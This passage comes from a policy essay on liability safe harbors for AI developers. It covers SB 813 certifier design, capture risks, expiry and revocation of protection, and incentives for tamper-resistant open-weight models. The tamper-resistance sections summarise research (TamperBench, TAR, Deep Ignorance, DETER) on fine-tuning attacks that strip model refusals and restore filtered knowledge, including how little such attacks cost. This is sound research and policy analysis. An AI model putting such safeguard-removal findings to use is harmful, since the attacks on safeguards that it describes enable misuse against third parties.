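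### Certifier independence in SB 813

Companies can also gain influence by supplying the experts who judge them. The March 2025 version of California SB 813 tried to prevent this by requiring the attorney general to consider whether a would-be certifier was independent of the AI industry. But the Senate Judiciary Committee found that the bill set no minimum level of independence and listed no specific factors to consider.

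Each certifier would also have audited its own independence every year, reviewing its board, its funding and the role of civil society in its work, and reported the results to the attorney general. The attorney general could have revoked the authority of a certifier that lost its independence, but would have depended largely on the certifier's own reports to find out.

The bill also barred the attorney general from modifying a certifier's plan. It required at least one designation, and opponents warned that the attorney general might have to choose an applicant even if none was good enough. The ban on modifying plans might be reasonable if the attorney general could reject every weak plan and wait for a better one. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify and that it was one of them. If Fathom had been the only serious applicant,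 the attorney general could not have changed its plan or turned it down.

Fathom had an interest in becoming a certifier. Certifiers need developers to volunteer, so Fathom had a reason to prefer conditions that developers would accept. This conflict of interest is grounds for suspicion, but Fathom was not itself a developer writing its own rules, and the conflict doesn't prove that it wanted weak standards.

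The bill's later history is evidence against capture. The committee described Fathom's interest in a public document, and McNerney accepted amendments requiring conflict-of-interest rules. Certifiers would have had to report on their boards, their donors and how much they earned from certification. Moss and Carpenter argue that American government has many defenses of this kind, including public comment and press scrutiny, and that people who allege capture often overlook them.

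The enacted law has stronger rules on independence. According to the text GovBuddy reproduces, the state agency must consider whether a verification organization is free from the assessed company's control and doesn't depend on it for operations or management. The agency must also create procedures for deciding whether to suspend an organization, and these must take conflicts of interest into account.

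But the law gives AI companies a role in developing the standards. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The law doesn't set a ratio of engineers to safety experts or require a consumer representative, though the agency must consult consumer, labor and civil society organizations "as appropriate".

Engineers from rival companies may expose each other's weak practices, but they share an interest in standards that none of their employers finds expensive to meet. The agency makes the final decisions and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. A weak standard would also do less damage than under the original bill, because an audit is now only evidence and a victim's lawyer could argue to the jury that the standard behind it was too low.

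### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation shows how a regulator's reliance on company experts can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration authorizes employees of aircraft manufacturers to do much of its certification work, and Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

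In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were authorized to represent the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. The staff's report also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

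The cases in which experts were overruled come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than anything in the history of the three AI bills. But they don't show that delegation always fails, since the FAA had relied on company employees for decades while flying became much safer. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

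An AI certifier would be a separate organization, so a developer could not discipline its reviewers as an employer can, but the developer could still switch certifiers. Safe harbors compare less favorably with the Boeing case on lawsuits. FAA approval did not give Boeing immunity, and in 2021 the company accepted liability for compensatory damages to the families of people killed in the Ethiopia crash. The first version of SB 813 would have combined private approval with a defense against claims like theirs.

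### Disagreement within the industry

Supporters of safe harbors can point out that industry is divided over these bills. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 813, and Anthropic opposed SB 3444 while OpenAI supported it. If the AI industry controlled the bills, its members would presumably have agreed on what they wanted.

The disagreement makes it unlikely that developers as a group designed SB 813. But the Chamber and TechNet objected partly because the bill gave companies too little influence. TechNet feared that certifiers would rely on "overly academic approaches" and neglect companies' knowledge of their internal testing. That knowledge is valuable, but giving companies more say over certifiers would have made capture easier.

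Anthropic's opposition is better evidence for the reply, because it opposed protection it might have received itself. It helped give Illinois legislators a public argument against the bill, and the bill stalled. A company may also have commercial reasons for such a position, because if it already spends heavily on safety, it loses less from strict rules than its rivals do. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed thought large companies sometimes support regulation when their competitors are behaving in unpopular ways. Mixed motives don't make Anthropic's argument wrong, but the public can't count on a rival company to object every time.

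Rivals are also more likely to disagree about a whole bill than about its technical details. OpenAI and Anthropic could disagree about immunity and still both prefer a test that their current models pass. Decisions about those details attract less attention than a legislative vote, and trade associations can present their largest members' preferences as an industry consensus.

### Expertise that only developers have

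Regulators can't write sensible conditions without help from people who build AI models. Developers know which tests they have tried, how their models failed and what a safeguard costs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to those who know more, but the dominant technology companies that supply the expertise have a stake in the outcome.

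Moss and Carpenter discuss work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who argues that in complex fields policy can favor industry even when regulators are trying to serve the public. Regulators need information that only companies have, and companies can use that need to their advantage. The resulting policy may still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation. The presence of engineers in California's working groups is therefore not evidence of capture by itself.

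Regulators can use developers' knowledge without letting developers make the decisions. Alder's engineers could explain how easily further training removes their model's refusals, while people with no stake in the company decide how resistant to removal the refusals must be. Moss and Carpenter's defenses against capture include diverse outside experts and official devil's advocates within agencies. Wei and colleagues recommend funding technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials can consult experts other than the developers.

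Private certification could make that expertise harder to build. In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that governments would have less reason to understand AI if private organizations did the work. Officials might then be unable to tell a good certifier from a bad one. Leicht does not reject private governance, but he thinks governments must expand their own expertise at the same time.

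Outsiders can gain more of this knowledge about open-weight models, since they can test the published weights themselves. But they still can't see the training data or the developer's unpublished tests.

### Whether competition would raise standards

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the most developed answer to capture, which they call "regulatory markets". The government would set goals and license several competing private regulators to meet them. Each company would have to choose a regulator but could switch to another. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce cheaper and better methods, including AI tools for monitoring compliance.

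*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on their idea. Ball wrote the paper while he was a fellow at Fathom, but he presents the views in it as his own. In his plan, a public commission licenses private certifiers, which write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Participation is voluntary. A certified developer is immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

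Ball recognizes that certifiers may need to hire people from the companies they oversee, and that some of these people may still have a financial stake in those companies. He suggests requiring those hires to sell their stakes, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting the share of staff with industry experience. These proposals are much more specific than anything in the first version of SB 813.

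Competition usually improves a product when buyers suffer from poor quality. A developer that buys a certificate mainly wants immunity, which is the same whether the certifier is strict or lax. Potential victims, such as the dialysis patient, suffer from a lax certificate, but they don't choose the certifier. Leicht compares certifiers to the credit rating agencies that gave good ratings to highly risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies faced serious scrutiny only after the crisis.

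Ball's main safeguard is a shared penalty. If the commission revokes a certifier's license for negligence, all of the certifier's clients lose their immunity. Developers would have a reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency, because another client's disaster could end their own protection.

The safeguard works only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose immunity is worth $40 million a year to Alder, and a strict certifier costs $3 million a year more than a lax one. If the lax certifier has a 6 percent chance of losing its license each year and the strict one has a 1 percent chance, choosing the strict one saves Alder an expected 5 percent of $40 million, or $2 million, so the lax one is still the better deal. If the lax certifier's risk rose to 11 percent, the strict one would save Alder an expected $4 million and be worth the extra cost.

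A commission might struggle to make the risk that high. A certifier could be careless for years before anything went wrong, and the commission might never connect harm from an untraceable open-weight copy to the certifier that approved the model. Ball's periodic audits of certifiers would help if the auditors could recognize poor testing. But revoking a license, a penalty Ball himself calls a blunt instrument, would also punish the certifier's careful clients, and the commission might hesitate to do it if one certifier covered most of the industry.

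Voluntary participation also limits how strict the standards can be. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, a company can't escape regulation by refusing to choose a regulator, so the government can raise the minimum standard for everyone. Under Ball's plan, a developer that finds every certifier too demanding can return to ordinary liability. No developer would knowingly spend more on certification than it expected to gain from immunity and a better reputation. Ball welcomes this as a market test of whether private governance works better than lawsuits, but only developers take part. Many would choose the system that cost them least, even if it left more victims without compensation.

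Competition is more likely to raise standards where the government can observe results and compare certifiers. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually set targets based on the number of incidents that cause injury or property damage. That might work for frequent harms, such as fraud. It would do little to distinguish careful certifiers from careless ones when the harms are catastrophes like those in SB 3444, because both could go many years without one.

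Weaker legal protection would also help. Ball considers replacing immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A victim could then challenge the presumption by showing that the certifier had missed obvious problems, so a strict certifier's approval would protect a developer better in court than a lax one's. That would give Alder a legal reason to pay the extra $3 million.

Open-weight developers might need a separate certifier because, as Ball notes, they often can't provide common safeguards such as usage monitoring. A certifier that worked mainly with closed models might require these safeguards and so exclude open-weight developers. Ball would allow specialized certifiers with standards suited to open models, but a specialist with only a few clients would depend heavily on keeping each one.

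## Whether protection removes the reason to build tamper-resistant models

Even well-designed conditions for liability protection give a developer no legal reason to do more once it has met them. For open-weight models, the most valuable extra work may be on tamper-resistance, which is how well a model's safeguards survive attempts to remove them by modifying its weights.

The economic theory behind this worry draws heavily on Steven Shavell's work on liability and safety regulation. A company that must pay for the harm it causes will take a precaution if it costs less than the damages the company expects to avoid. If the company has immunity, it has no damages to avoid, so it spends only what it needs to qualify.

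### A worked example

Alder is about to publish the weights of a new model. There is a 2 percent chance that someone will strip out its safeguards and use it in an attack that causes $500 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. For $4 million, Alder could make the model tamper-resistant, which would cut the chance to 0.8 percent and the expected harm to $4 million. Spending $4 million would therefore prevent $6 million of expected harm.

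The table shows Alder's expected costs under strict liability, under negligence, and under a safe harbor that grants immunity to any developer that spends $1 million on tests and publishes the results.

| Legal rule | Alder skips tamper-resistance | Alder builds it | Cheaper for Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million in damages | $4 million for the work and $4 million in damages | Build |
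| Negligence | $10 million in damages | $4 million for the work | Build |
| Safe harbor | $1 million for tests | $1 million for tests and $4 million for the work | Skip |

Under strict liability, building the safeguard saves Alder $2 million. Under negligence it saves $6 million, because a careful developer owes no damages. The second figure assumes that a court would find it careless to skip a $4 million precaution that prevents $6 million of harm. The victims would also have to prove that the safeguard would more likely than not have stopped the attack, which is the usual standard in a civil case. They probably could, since it would have stopped 60 percent of such attacks.

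Under the safe harbor, Alder runs its tests and leaves the model as it is. The total cost of precautions and expected harm is $11 million, of which victims bear $10 million. Under either liability rule, the total is $8 million. The tests might be worth their cost if they led Alder to fix some other problem, but Alder would still have no financial reason to build the tamper-resistance.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee made the same point about SB 813 in 2025. It wrote that developers would do just enough to stay certified, so the bill would set a ceiling for AI governance, whereas SB 1047, vetoed the year before, would have created a floor.

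### When the developer can't pay

The example assumes that Alder could pay $500 million. If everything it owns were worth only $150 million, no court could collect more than that, and Alder would be judgment-proof beyond that amount. Its expected loss from a 2 percent chance of liability would be only $3 million, although the expected harm to other people would still be $10 million.

| Legal rule | Alder skips tamper-resistance | Alder builds it | Cheaper for Alder |
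|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $3 million | $5.2 million | Skip |
| Negligence | $3 million | $4 million | Skip |
| Safe harbor | $1 million | $5 million | Skip |

Neither liability rule now gives Alder enough financial reason to build a tamper-resistant model. With these figures, it would need assets of at least $200 million under negligence and about $333 million under strict liability. The threshold is lower under negligence because taking care removes all of the developer's liability, while under strict liability it removes only part.

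The objection is therefore weaker for small developers than for rich ones, since liability never gave a university laboratory the incentive that the safe harbor is said to remove. The safe harbor might even improve the laboratory's conduct a little, because the laboratory would spend $1 million on tests to avoid $3 million of expected liability. But it would still take up to $150 million of compensation away from victims, and it would discourage cheaper precautions that liability does support. For example, if Alder could get the same tamper-resistance for $1.5 million, it would add the feature under either liability rule, even with only $150 million to lose, but would skip it under the safe harbor.

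Weil favors compulsory insurance, which is one remedy for the judgment-proof problem, and would require more cover for models with more hazardous capabilities. Suppose Alder must insure against the full $500 million under strict liability, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $10 million for the ordinary model and $4 million for the tamper-resistant one, so Alder again has a reason to spend $4 million on tamper resistance, because doing so saves $6 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can tell the two models apart. Weil also accepts that some possible disasters are too large for any insurance policy to cover.

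For those, he would have courts award punitive damages in near misses. If a criminal used a stripped copy of Alder's model to do $2 million of damage, and the case showed that the same copy could have done far more, the court could add damages that reflected the larger risk. Alder would pay while it still had money. A safe harbor as broad as the first version of SB 813 would block the smaller suit too, so the court could not award those damages. Illinois SB 3444 would allow the smaller suit, because the bill covers only the largest disasters.

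### Training refusals to survive

In the example, $4 million buys a large reduction in risk. Whether developers can buy a similar reduction today depends on the research, which has followed two main approaches.

The older approach tries to make a model's refusals harder to remove. Attackers usually remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples. Developers can simulate these attacks during training and adjust the model until its refusals survive them. TAR, a method from 2024, works this way.

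Later tests have been discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had special defenses. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model. They required the model to keep at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that has lost its abilities is not much use to a criminal. The attacks pushed all 21 models above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complied with harmful requests.

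TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without a defense. But even before anyone tampered with it, the version its inventors had released answered only about 18 percent of the general questions correctly, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

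Refusals can also weaken without an attacker. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, so a company that adapts an open-weight model for its own business may accidentally remove some of the model's safeguards.

### Filtering the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. A newer approach tries to keep the model from learning it by removing dangerous material from the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of documents.

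In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. A keyword list flagged about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In one version, a second program checked flagged documents from the last stage of training and put back those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

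The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. Models with the best earlier defenses could withstand less than a tenth as much, and those defenses usually failed within several hundred steps.

Filtering has known gaps. The models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. A second defense, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous text, helped, but nothing the researchers tried withstood an attack combining fine-tuning with supplied information. They also suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Filtering might therefore have done little for the dialysis patient, because writing ransomware draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which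 no developer would filter out.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Someone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think the data may be harder to get than the computing power, and note that a research dataset and tests on hazardous knowledge like those they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 in computing costs. Their own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and removed viral proteins from the training data. Filtering weakened the models' abilities with viral proteins, as intended, and had a greater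 effect on the larger models. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of those abilities, at a cost of $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, call safeguarding open-weight models an unsolved problem.

### The best results of 2026

Two other groups improved on filtering whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the medical words and phrases from each document. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest was so poor at medical text that an unfiltered model could have matched it with one seven-thousandth of the computing. If they had filtered whole documents instead, the unfiltered model would have needed about one-thirtieth.

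The 7,000-fold figure describes how little medicine the model learned. Filtering had a much smaller effect on how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterward. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading method of "unlearning", in which a developer tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Rathi and Radford also answered a common worry about filtering, that a model without knowledge of a subject could not recognize what to refuse. Their filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one.

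*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning to restore the lost ability as with filtering alone. The advantage was threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work better as models grow. However, Glarou and Jaggi used slightly different settings for the largest model.

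The attack still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data, and every defense in the study eventually failed. Glarou and Jaggi warn that their results may not hold for larger models or for knowledge that is actually dangerous.

On this evidence, a drop in risk from 2 percent to 0.8 percent looks optimistic for a skilled attacker with good data. But filtering is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it achieves much less. If it adds 1 percent, or $1 million, to the cost of a $100 million training run, it pays for itself by lowering the chance of a $500 million disaster by 0.2 percentage points. It could do that by stopping only the less capable attackers. A wealthy developer would have a reason to pay for even that small improvement under strict liability, but not under immunity.

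The research also affects what a negligence suit could achieve. A plaintiff could hardly blame Alder for failing to harden its refusals, since no defense in *TamperBench* withstood full-strength tampering without a serious loss of ability. If the attack had relied on biological knowledge, she could more plausibly blame Alder for failing to filter that knowledge out. The limits of negligence support Weil's case for strict liability, which would also give developers a reason to invent better methods.

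### Whether liability is too uncertain to matter

Defenders of safe harbors can reply that liability for modified copies is too uncertain to motivate anyone today. If developers already ignore the risk of a lawsuit, a safe harbor does little to weaken their incentive to build tamper-resistant models.

In the worked example, liability can give Alder a reason to build a tamper-resistant model even when victims often fail to recover. If Alder can pay $500 million, and victims would identify it and win in only half of the cases where it had been careless, skipping tamper-resistance would cost it $5 million under negligence, more than the $4 million for the work. The incentive disappears if victims' chance of success falls below 40 percent. Under strict liability, the threshold is about 67 percent, although victims would also have less to prove.

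For open-weight models, the true figure could easily be below 40 percent, because victims often can't trace the model. The reply may therefore be right about many attacks, especially small ones that nobody investigates closely. It is less convincing for a $500 million disaster, because governments and insurers would work hard to trace the model.

When victims' chances of recovering damages are near the threshold, even mild protection can remove a developer's reason to build a tamper-resistant model. Suppose victims have a 60 percent chance of tracing the model and winning under ordinary negligence law. Alder's expected damages are $6 million, so it builds the tamper-resistant model. If the law adds a rebuttable presumption of due care that victims would overcome 60 percent of the time, their overall chance falls to 36 percent. Alder's expected damages fall to $3.6 million, and it no longer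 has a financial reason to build the model.

The uncertainty may also shrink, since a few court decisions could settle who is responsible for altered copies, and investigators may get better at identifying models. Developers choose their training data long before an attack, so they have to guess what the law will be when a case arises. Immunity would let them make that choice without considering future liability.

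### What developers do already

Liability is not the only reason to build safeguards. A company whose model helped cause a disaster would lose customers and face scrutiny from regulators, whatever a court decided.

Developers take some of these precautions even without a safe harbor. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had said they filtered harmful material from their training data, though none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. OpenAI filtered some hazardous documents out of the data for gpt-oss. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of two open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left the genomes or proteins of many viruses out of the training data.

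It is hard to tell from these examples how liability affects developers, because the developers faced ordinary tort law, public opinion and the prospect of regulation all at once, and the papers that describe their filtering don't say which of these mattered. The California committee's warning that certified developers would stop improving was based on economic reasoning, not on how AI companies had behaved. The worked example shows which choice would be cheaper for Alder, but real companies don't always make the cheaper choice.

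Reputation also has some of the same weaknesses as liability. If nobody can trace an attack to Alder's model, Alder's reputation doesn't suffer. And customers may punish a developer for the safeguard itself. Few people would choose a model that had lost more than half of its score on general questions, as the version with TAR did. Filtering harms performance less, but Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text made their models slightly worse at biology, a neighboring subject. A developer that sells to research laboratories would notice the difference.

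Regulation could be more effective if it required tamper-resistance directly. The California and New York laws on safety frameworks and incident reports don't require it. A developer can accurately describe its safeguards in a published framework and still release weights from which someone can strip those safeguards in an afternoon.

### Making tamper-resistance a condition

A safe harbor could answer the objection by also requiring tamper resistance. Suppose Alder must publish its tests and make the model tamper-resistant to qualify, at a total cost of $5 million. If Alder can pay $500 million and would otherwise be strictly liable, it will accept these terms, because staying out of the safe harbor would cost it $8 million. The public then gets the same protection as under strict liability, but victims lose their compensation.

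The offer is less attractive under negligence, because a careful developer already owes nothing. Alder can build the safeguard for $4 million and stay out, so it would join only if avoiding lawsuits altogether were worth another $1 million. If Alder had only $150 million, it would also stay out, because ignoring the risk would cost it $3 million, less than the safeguard. Only a compulsory rule or compulsory insurance would then make it build the safeguard.

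The condition would also need a measurable definition of "tamper-resistant". A regulator would have to specify what kind of attack the model must survive, how long the attack lasts and how much ability the model may lose. Hossain and colleagues found that researchers had no agreed way to test tamper resistance. Developers often report that their new defenses survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but the best defenses survive only several hundred when other people attack them.

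The result of a tamper-resistance test can depend on the choice of attack. In one *TamperBench* experiment, a mild attack raised an 8-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score to 0.56. Booster, a defense tuned against that attack, lowered the score to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor the other defense in the experiment kept any model below 0.82. A safe harbor that specified the mild attack would have given the developer immunity even though a determined criminal could still remove the model's safeguards.

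The unit of measurement matters just as much. The largest model in *DETER* would meet a rule that required ten times the resistance of ordinary filtering, but none of the defenses described here would come close to meeting one that required an attacker to spend at least $1 million on computing. The regulator would also have to decide whether to count the cost of the attacker's data. That cost could be most of the obstacle, but it would disappear as soon as somebody posted a suitable dataset online.

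A strict standard might exclude every developer of a dangerous open-weight model from liability protection. That would not ban such models, but legislators who wanted to help open-weight developers would be disappointed and would face pressure to lower the standard until current methods met it.

A standard that current methods can pass creates a different problem, because developers that meet it have no legal reason to try better ones. A 2024 law that named TAR would have required developers to use a method that badly damaged their models and barely slowed attackers. A 2025 law might have required document filtering, or resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Either 2025 standard would have given immunity to developers that copied *Deep Ignorance*, even after other methods produced better results in small models in 2026.

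Requiring a result is better than requiring a method, because developers can then look for cheaper ways to reach it. Legislators could also set the result somewhat beyond what anyone can do now. Immunity would then work like a prize, giving developers a reason to fund research until they reached it.

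## Expiry dates and revocation

The standard that developers meet today to gain liability protection will eventually be out of date, so legislators may want a way to end that protection. They can set an expiry date in advance or give someone the power to revoke the protection later. The choice matters most when nobody acts, because protection with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, while revocable protection continues until someone revokes it.

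### What can end

A sunset clause ends a law or a protection on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Protection can also end more narrowly, when a certifier loses its authorization or when one model loses its certificate.

| What ends | Who acts | On what evidence | Which premise it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute | Legislators, but only if they want to renew it | Lawsuits, accidents and research since they passed it | Capture, because supporters must win another public vote |
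| A certifier's authorization | The attorney general or a state agency | The certifier's methods, funding and record | Box-checking and capture |
| One model's protection | The certifier, or a judge in a lawsuit | New facts about the model or its developer | Tests at release that miss later capabilities |

None of these fully answers the fourth premise, that protection removes the reason to do more than the conditions require. The threat of revocation helps somewhat, because if Alder could lose its certificate over an accident, it has a reason to prevent accidents that the conditions don't cover. How strong that reason is depends on how often certificates are actually revoked.

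### How SB 813 would have ended protection

The March 2025 version of California SB 813 put no expiry date on its liability defense, but it did put one on certifiers. The attorney general's designation of a certifier would have lasted three years, after which the certifier could apply again. The attorney general could also have revoked a designation early on any of five grounds:

- The certifier's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
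- The certifier systematically failed to follow its plan.
- A material change compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- A model or application it had certified caused significant harm.

A certifier could have lost its designation over obsolete methods or a harmful model without doing anything wrong. That is harsh, but the risk would have given certifiers a reason to keep improving their tests. The attorney general did not have to revoke a designation even when there were grounds to, and could have forgiven a competent certifier for one accident.

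The bill required certifiers to decertify any model that no longer met their requirements. Since the defense applied only if the model was certified when the injury occurred, decertification would have ended the defense for later injuries. But each certifier wrote its own requirements, and its clients were the developers whose models it would have had to decertify.

The bill did not specify what happened to a certifier's existing certificates when the certifier lost its designation. It defined a certifier as an organization designated by the attorney general, so an injured person could argue that a certificate from a disqualified organization no longer counted. The developer would reply that the certificate had been valid when it was issued. If the developer was right, the attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation for using obsolete methods while every model it had tested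 with those methods stayed protected. Ball's plan avoids this problem because when a certifier loses its license for negligence, its clients lose their immunity.

### The Judiciary Committee's criticism

The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that revocation was the bill's only penalty, however serious a certifier's misconduct. After the pedestrian's death in the committee's self-driving vehicle example, the bill would only have let the attorney general revoke the certifier's designation.

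The attorney general would also have had trouble knowing when to act, because the office would have had little information besides the certifiers' own reports. The committee noted that several groups doubted whether the office had the money or the technical skill for the job. In May 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee described the cost to the state's Department of Justice as unknown but potentially significant. It held the bill back eleven days after its hearing, according to the legislative tracker Plural, so cost may have been one reason the bill stalled that year.

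The coalition of child protection and technology groups objected to the qualifying words in the grounds for revocation. The attorney general could have acted on inaccuracies only if they were "material", on failures only if they were systematic, and on repeated harm only if it was "significant". The California Chamber of Commerce also objected to some of this language, but because it gave companies no objective definition of significant harm. A certifier fighting to keep its designation would probably have argued over each of these words in court.

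High thresholds make sense for a penalty that can close an organization. But the bill had no milder penalties, so a certifier could skip an occasional test without risking any penalty.

### What the enacted law changed

The enacted law requires a state agency to write procedures for suspending or terminating a verification organization. The text on GovBuddy lists six matters that must be considered under those procedures, and these matters differ from the original grounds in several ways.

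| | March 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a designation | Three years | No fixed term |
| Milder penalty than removal | None | Suspension |
| Failure to follow standards | Only if systematic | Any failure to follow appropriate standards |
| False statements | In the certifier's plan | In its application, audit reports or required disclosures |
| Obsolete methods | Ground for revocation | Not listed |
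| Harm from an approved model | Ground for revocation | Not listed |
| Poor records or cybersecurity | Not listed | Listed |

The agency can use suspension to respond to smaller failures. The missing grounds may matter less than they seem to, because the agency must also consider conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an organization's integrity, objectivity or competence. That might include using outdated tests year after year or approving a model that then caused a disaster.

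Losing the fixed term matters more. Under the first version, a certifier had to persuade the attorney general again every three years. Now the agency has to act first, unless it adds a renewal requirement itself. Legislators also loosened the timetable for updating the rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in July 2026 that the bill then required a review of standards at least once a year. The enacted text requires only that the agency review its requirements "regularly".

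These weaknesses matter less now that a developer has no immunity for the agency to revoke. If an auditor lost its designation after approving Alder's model, the dialysis patient's lawyer could try to tell the jury, and the case would continue either way.

The House discussion draft of June 2026 was more flexible. According to the Assembly committee, a federal center would license verification organizations and could suspend them, revoke their licenses or discipline them in other ways. It could also refer their audit findings to the US attorney general for enforcement.

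### Revoking protection for a model nobody can recall

Suppose Alder publishes a certified model's weights in month one, and a criminal downloads a copy the same day. In month ten the certifier revokes the model's certificate after learning that the model can break into hospital networks. In month twelve the criminal uses his copy to attack a hospital, and a patient is injured.

If Alder had kept the model on its own servers, it could have shut the model down in month ten. Nobody can reverse the release of open weights, although the Assembly committee quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which argues that the release of dangerous models should be "blocked or reversed". Revoking liability protection can only change who pays for the harm, and the rule legislators choose affects what Alder does before and after it publishes.

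| Protection ends for | Can the patient sue Alder? | What Alder has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| All later injuries | Yes | Take more care before release, but hide dangers it discovers afterward |
| Later releases only | No | Publish early, before anyone finds a problem |
| Injuries after Alder ignored a known danger | Only if Alder knew and failed to act | Act on dangers it knows about, but avoid looking for more |

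The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have ended protection for all later injuries. This rule would mainly affect what developers do before they release a model. A developer that might lose its protection later has a reason to test more thoroughly than the certifier requires and, if the results are worrying, to keep the weights private.

After release, the same rule can reward silence. Suppose Alder's engineers discover the danger in month nine, before the certifier does. If Alder reports it, Alder loses its protection, but hospitals get time to prepare, which halves the expected damages for attacks with existing copies from $10 million to $5 million. If Alder says nothing, there is a 40 percent chance that the certifier will find the danger anyway and revoke the certificate, too late for hospitals to prepare. Alder would then expect to pay the full $10 million. Silence therefore costs Alder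 an expected $4 million, $1 million less than reporting.

Legislators could change that result by imposing a $5 million penalty whenever the certifier caught Alder concealing a danger, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $6 million. Or they could let a developer that reported promptly keep a rebuttable presumption of due care. If victims overcame the presumption 60 percent of the time, Alder's expected damages after reporting would fall to $3 million. Some victims would lose their compensation, but the presumption might prevent more injuries than a rule that encouraged Alder to keep quiet.

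Ending protection only for later releases removes most of Alder's reason to hide problems with existing copies, since it stays protected from lawsuits over those copies whatever it reports. But this barely counts as revocation for open-weight models. Each day of service from a hosted model could count as a later release, whereas Alder releases a set of weights only once. People then copy the weights from each other, so a criminal who gets them from a stranger's website in month eleven still has the weights Alder published in month one. Alder would keep its protection for that model indefinitely and lose it only for the next one.

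The known-danger rule looks fairer because it punishes only developers that could have done something. SB 813 moved toward it in January 2026, after losing its liability clause. According to the bill text on CalMatters, the state commission had to consider whether a certifier would watch for risks from fine-tuning, order corrective action and revoke a model's certificate if the developer did not act in time. That works if the developer can correct its model, but a developer of open weights could comply by publishing a warning and a safer version while a criminal kept using the old one.

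A known-danger rule also depends on what the developer knew, so a developer is safest if it stops investigating after publishing. The "had reason to know" standard in the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would solve that problem, but courts would then have to decide what a careful developer would have discovered, much as in an ordinary negligence trial.

Certificates that expire quickly could make revocation less important, because Alder would have to get its published model retested with the latest methods to stay protected. But even a six-month certificate might last too long. Testers would examine the model in months seven and thirteen, so an attack in month twelve would fall between tests. A university laboratory might also stop paying for tests once its researchers had moved on, and lose protection for a model that had never hurt anyone.

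### The Price-Anderson Act's expiry dates

Congress has set expiry dates on its cap on nuclear liability since 1957. The Price-Anderson Act originally capped liability for a single accident at $560 million, of which private insurers would cover $60 million and the government the rest. Supporters presented the cap as temporary help for a new industry, lasting ten years while insurers gained experience with reactors. Congress extended it in 1965, 1975, 1988, 2003, 2005 and 2024. The latest extension runs to the end of 2065.

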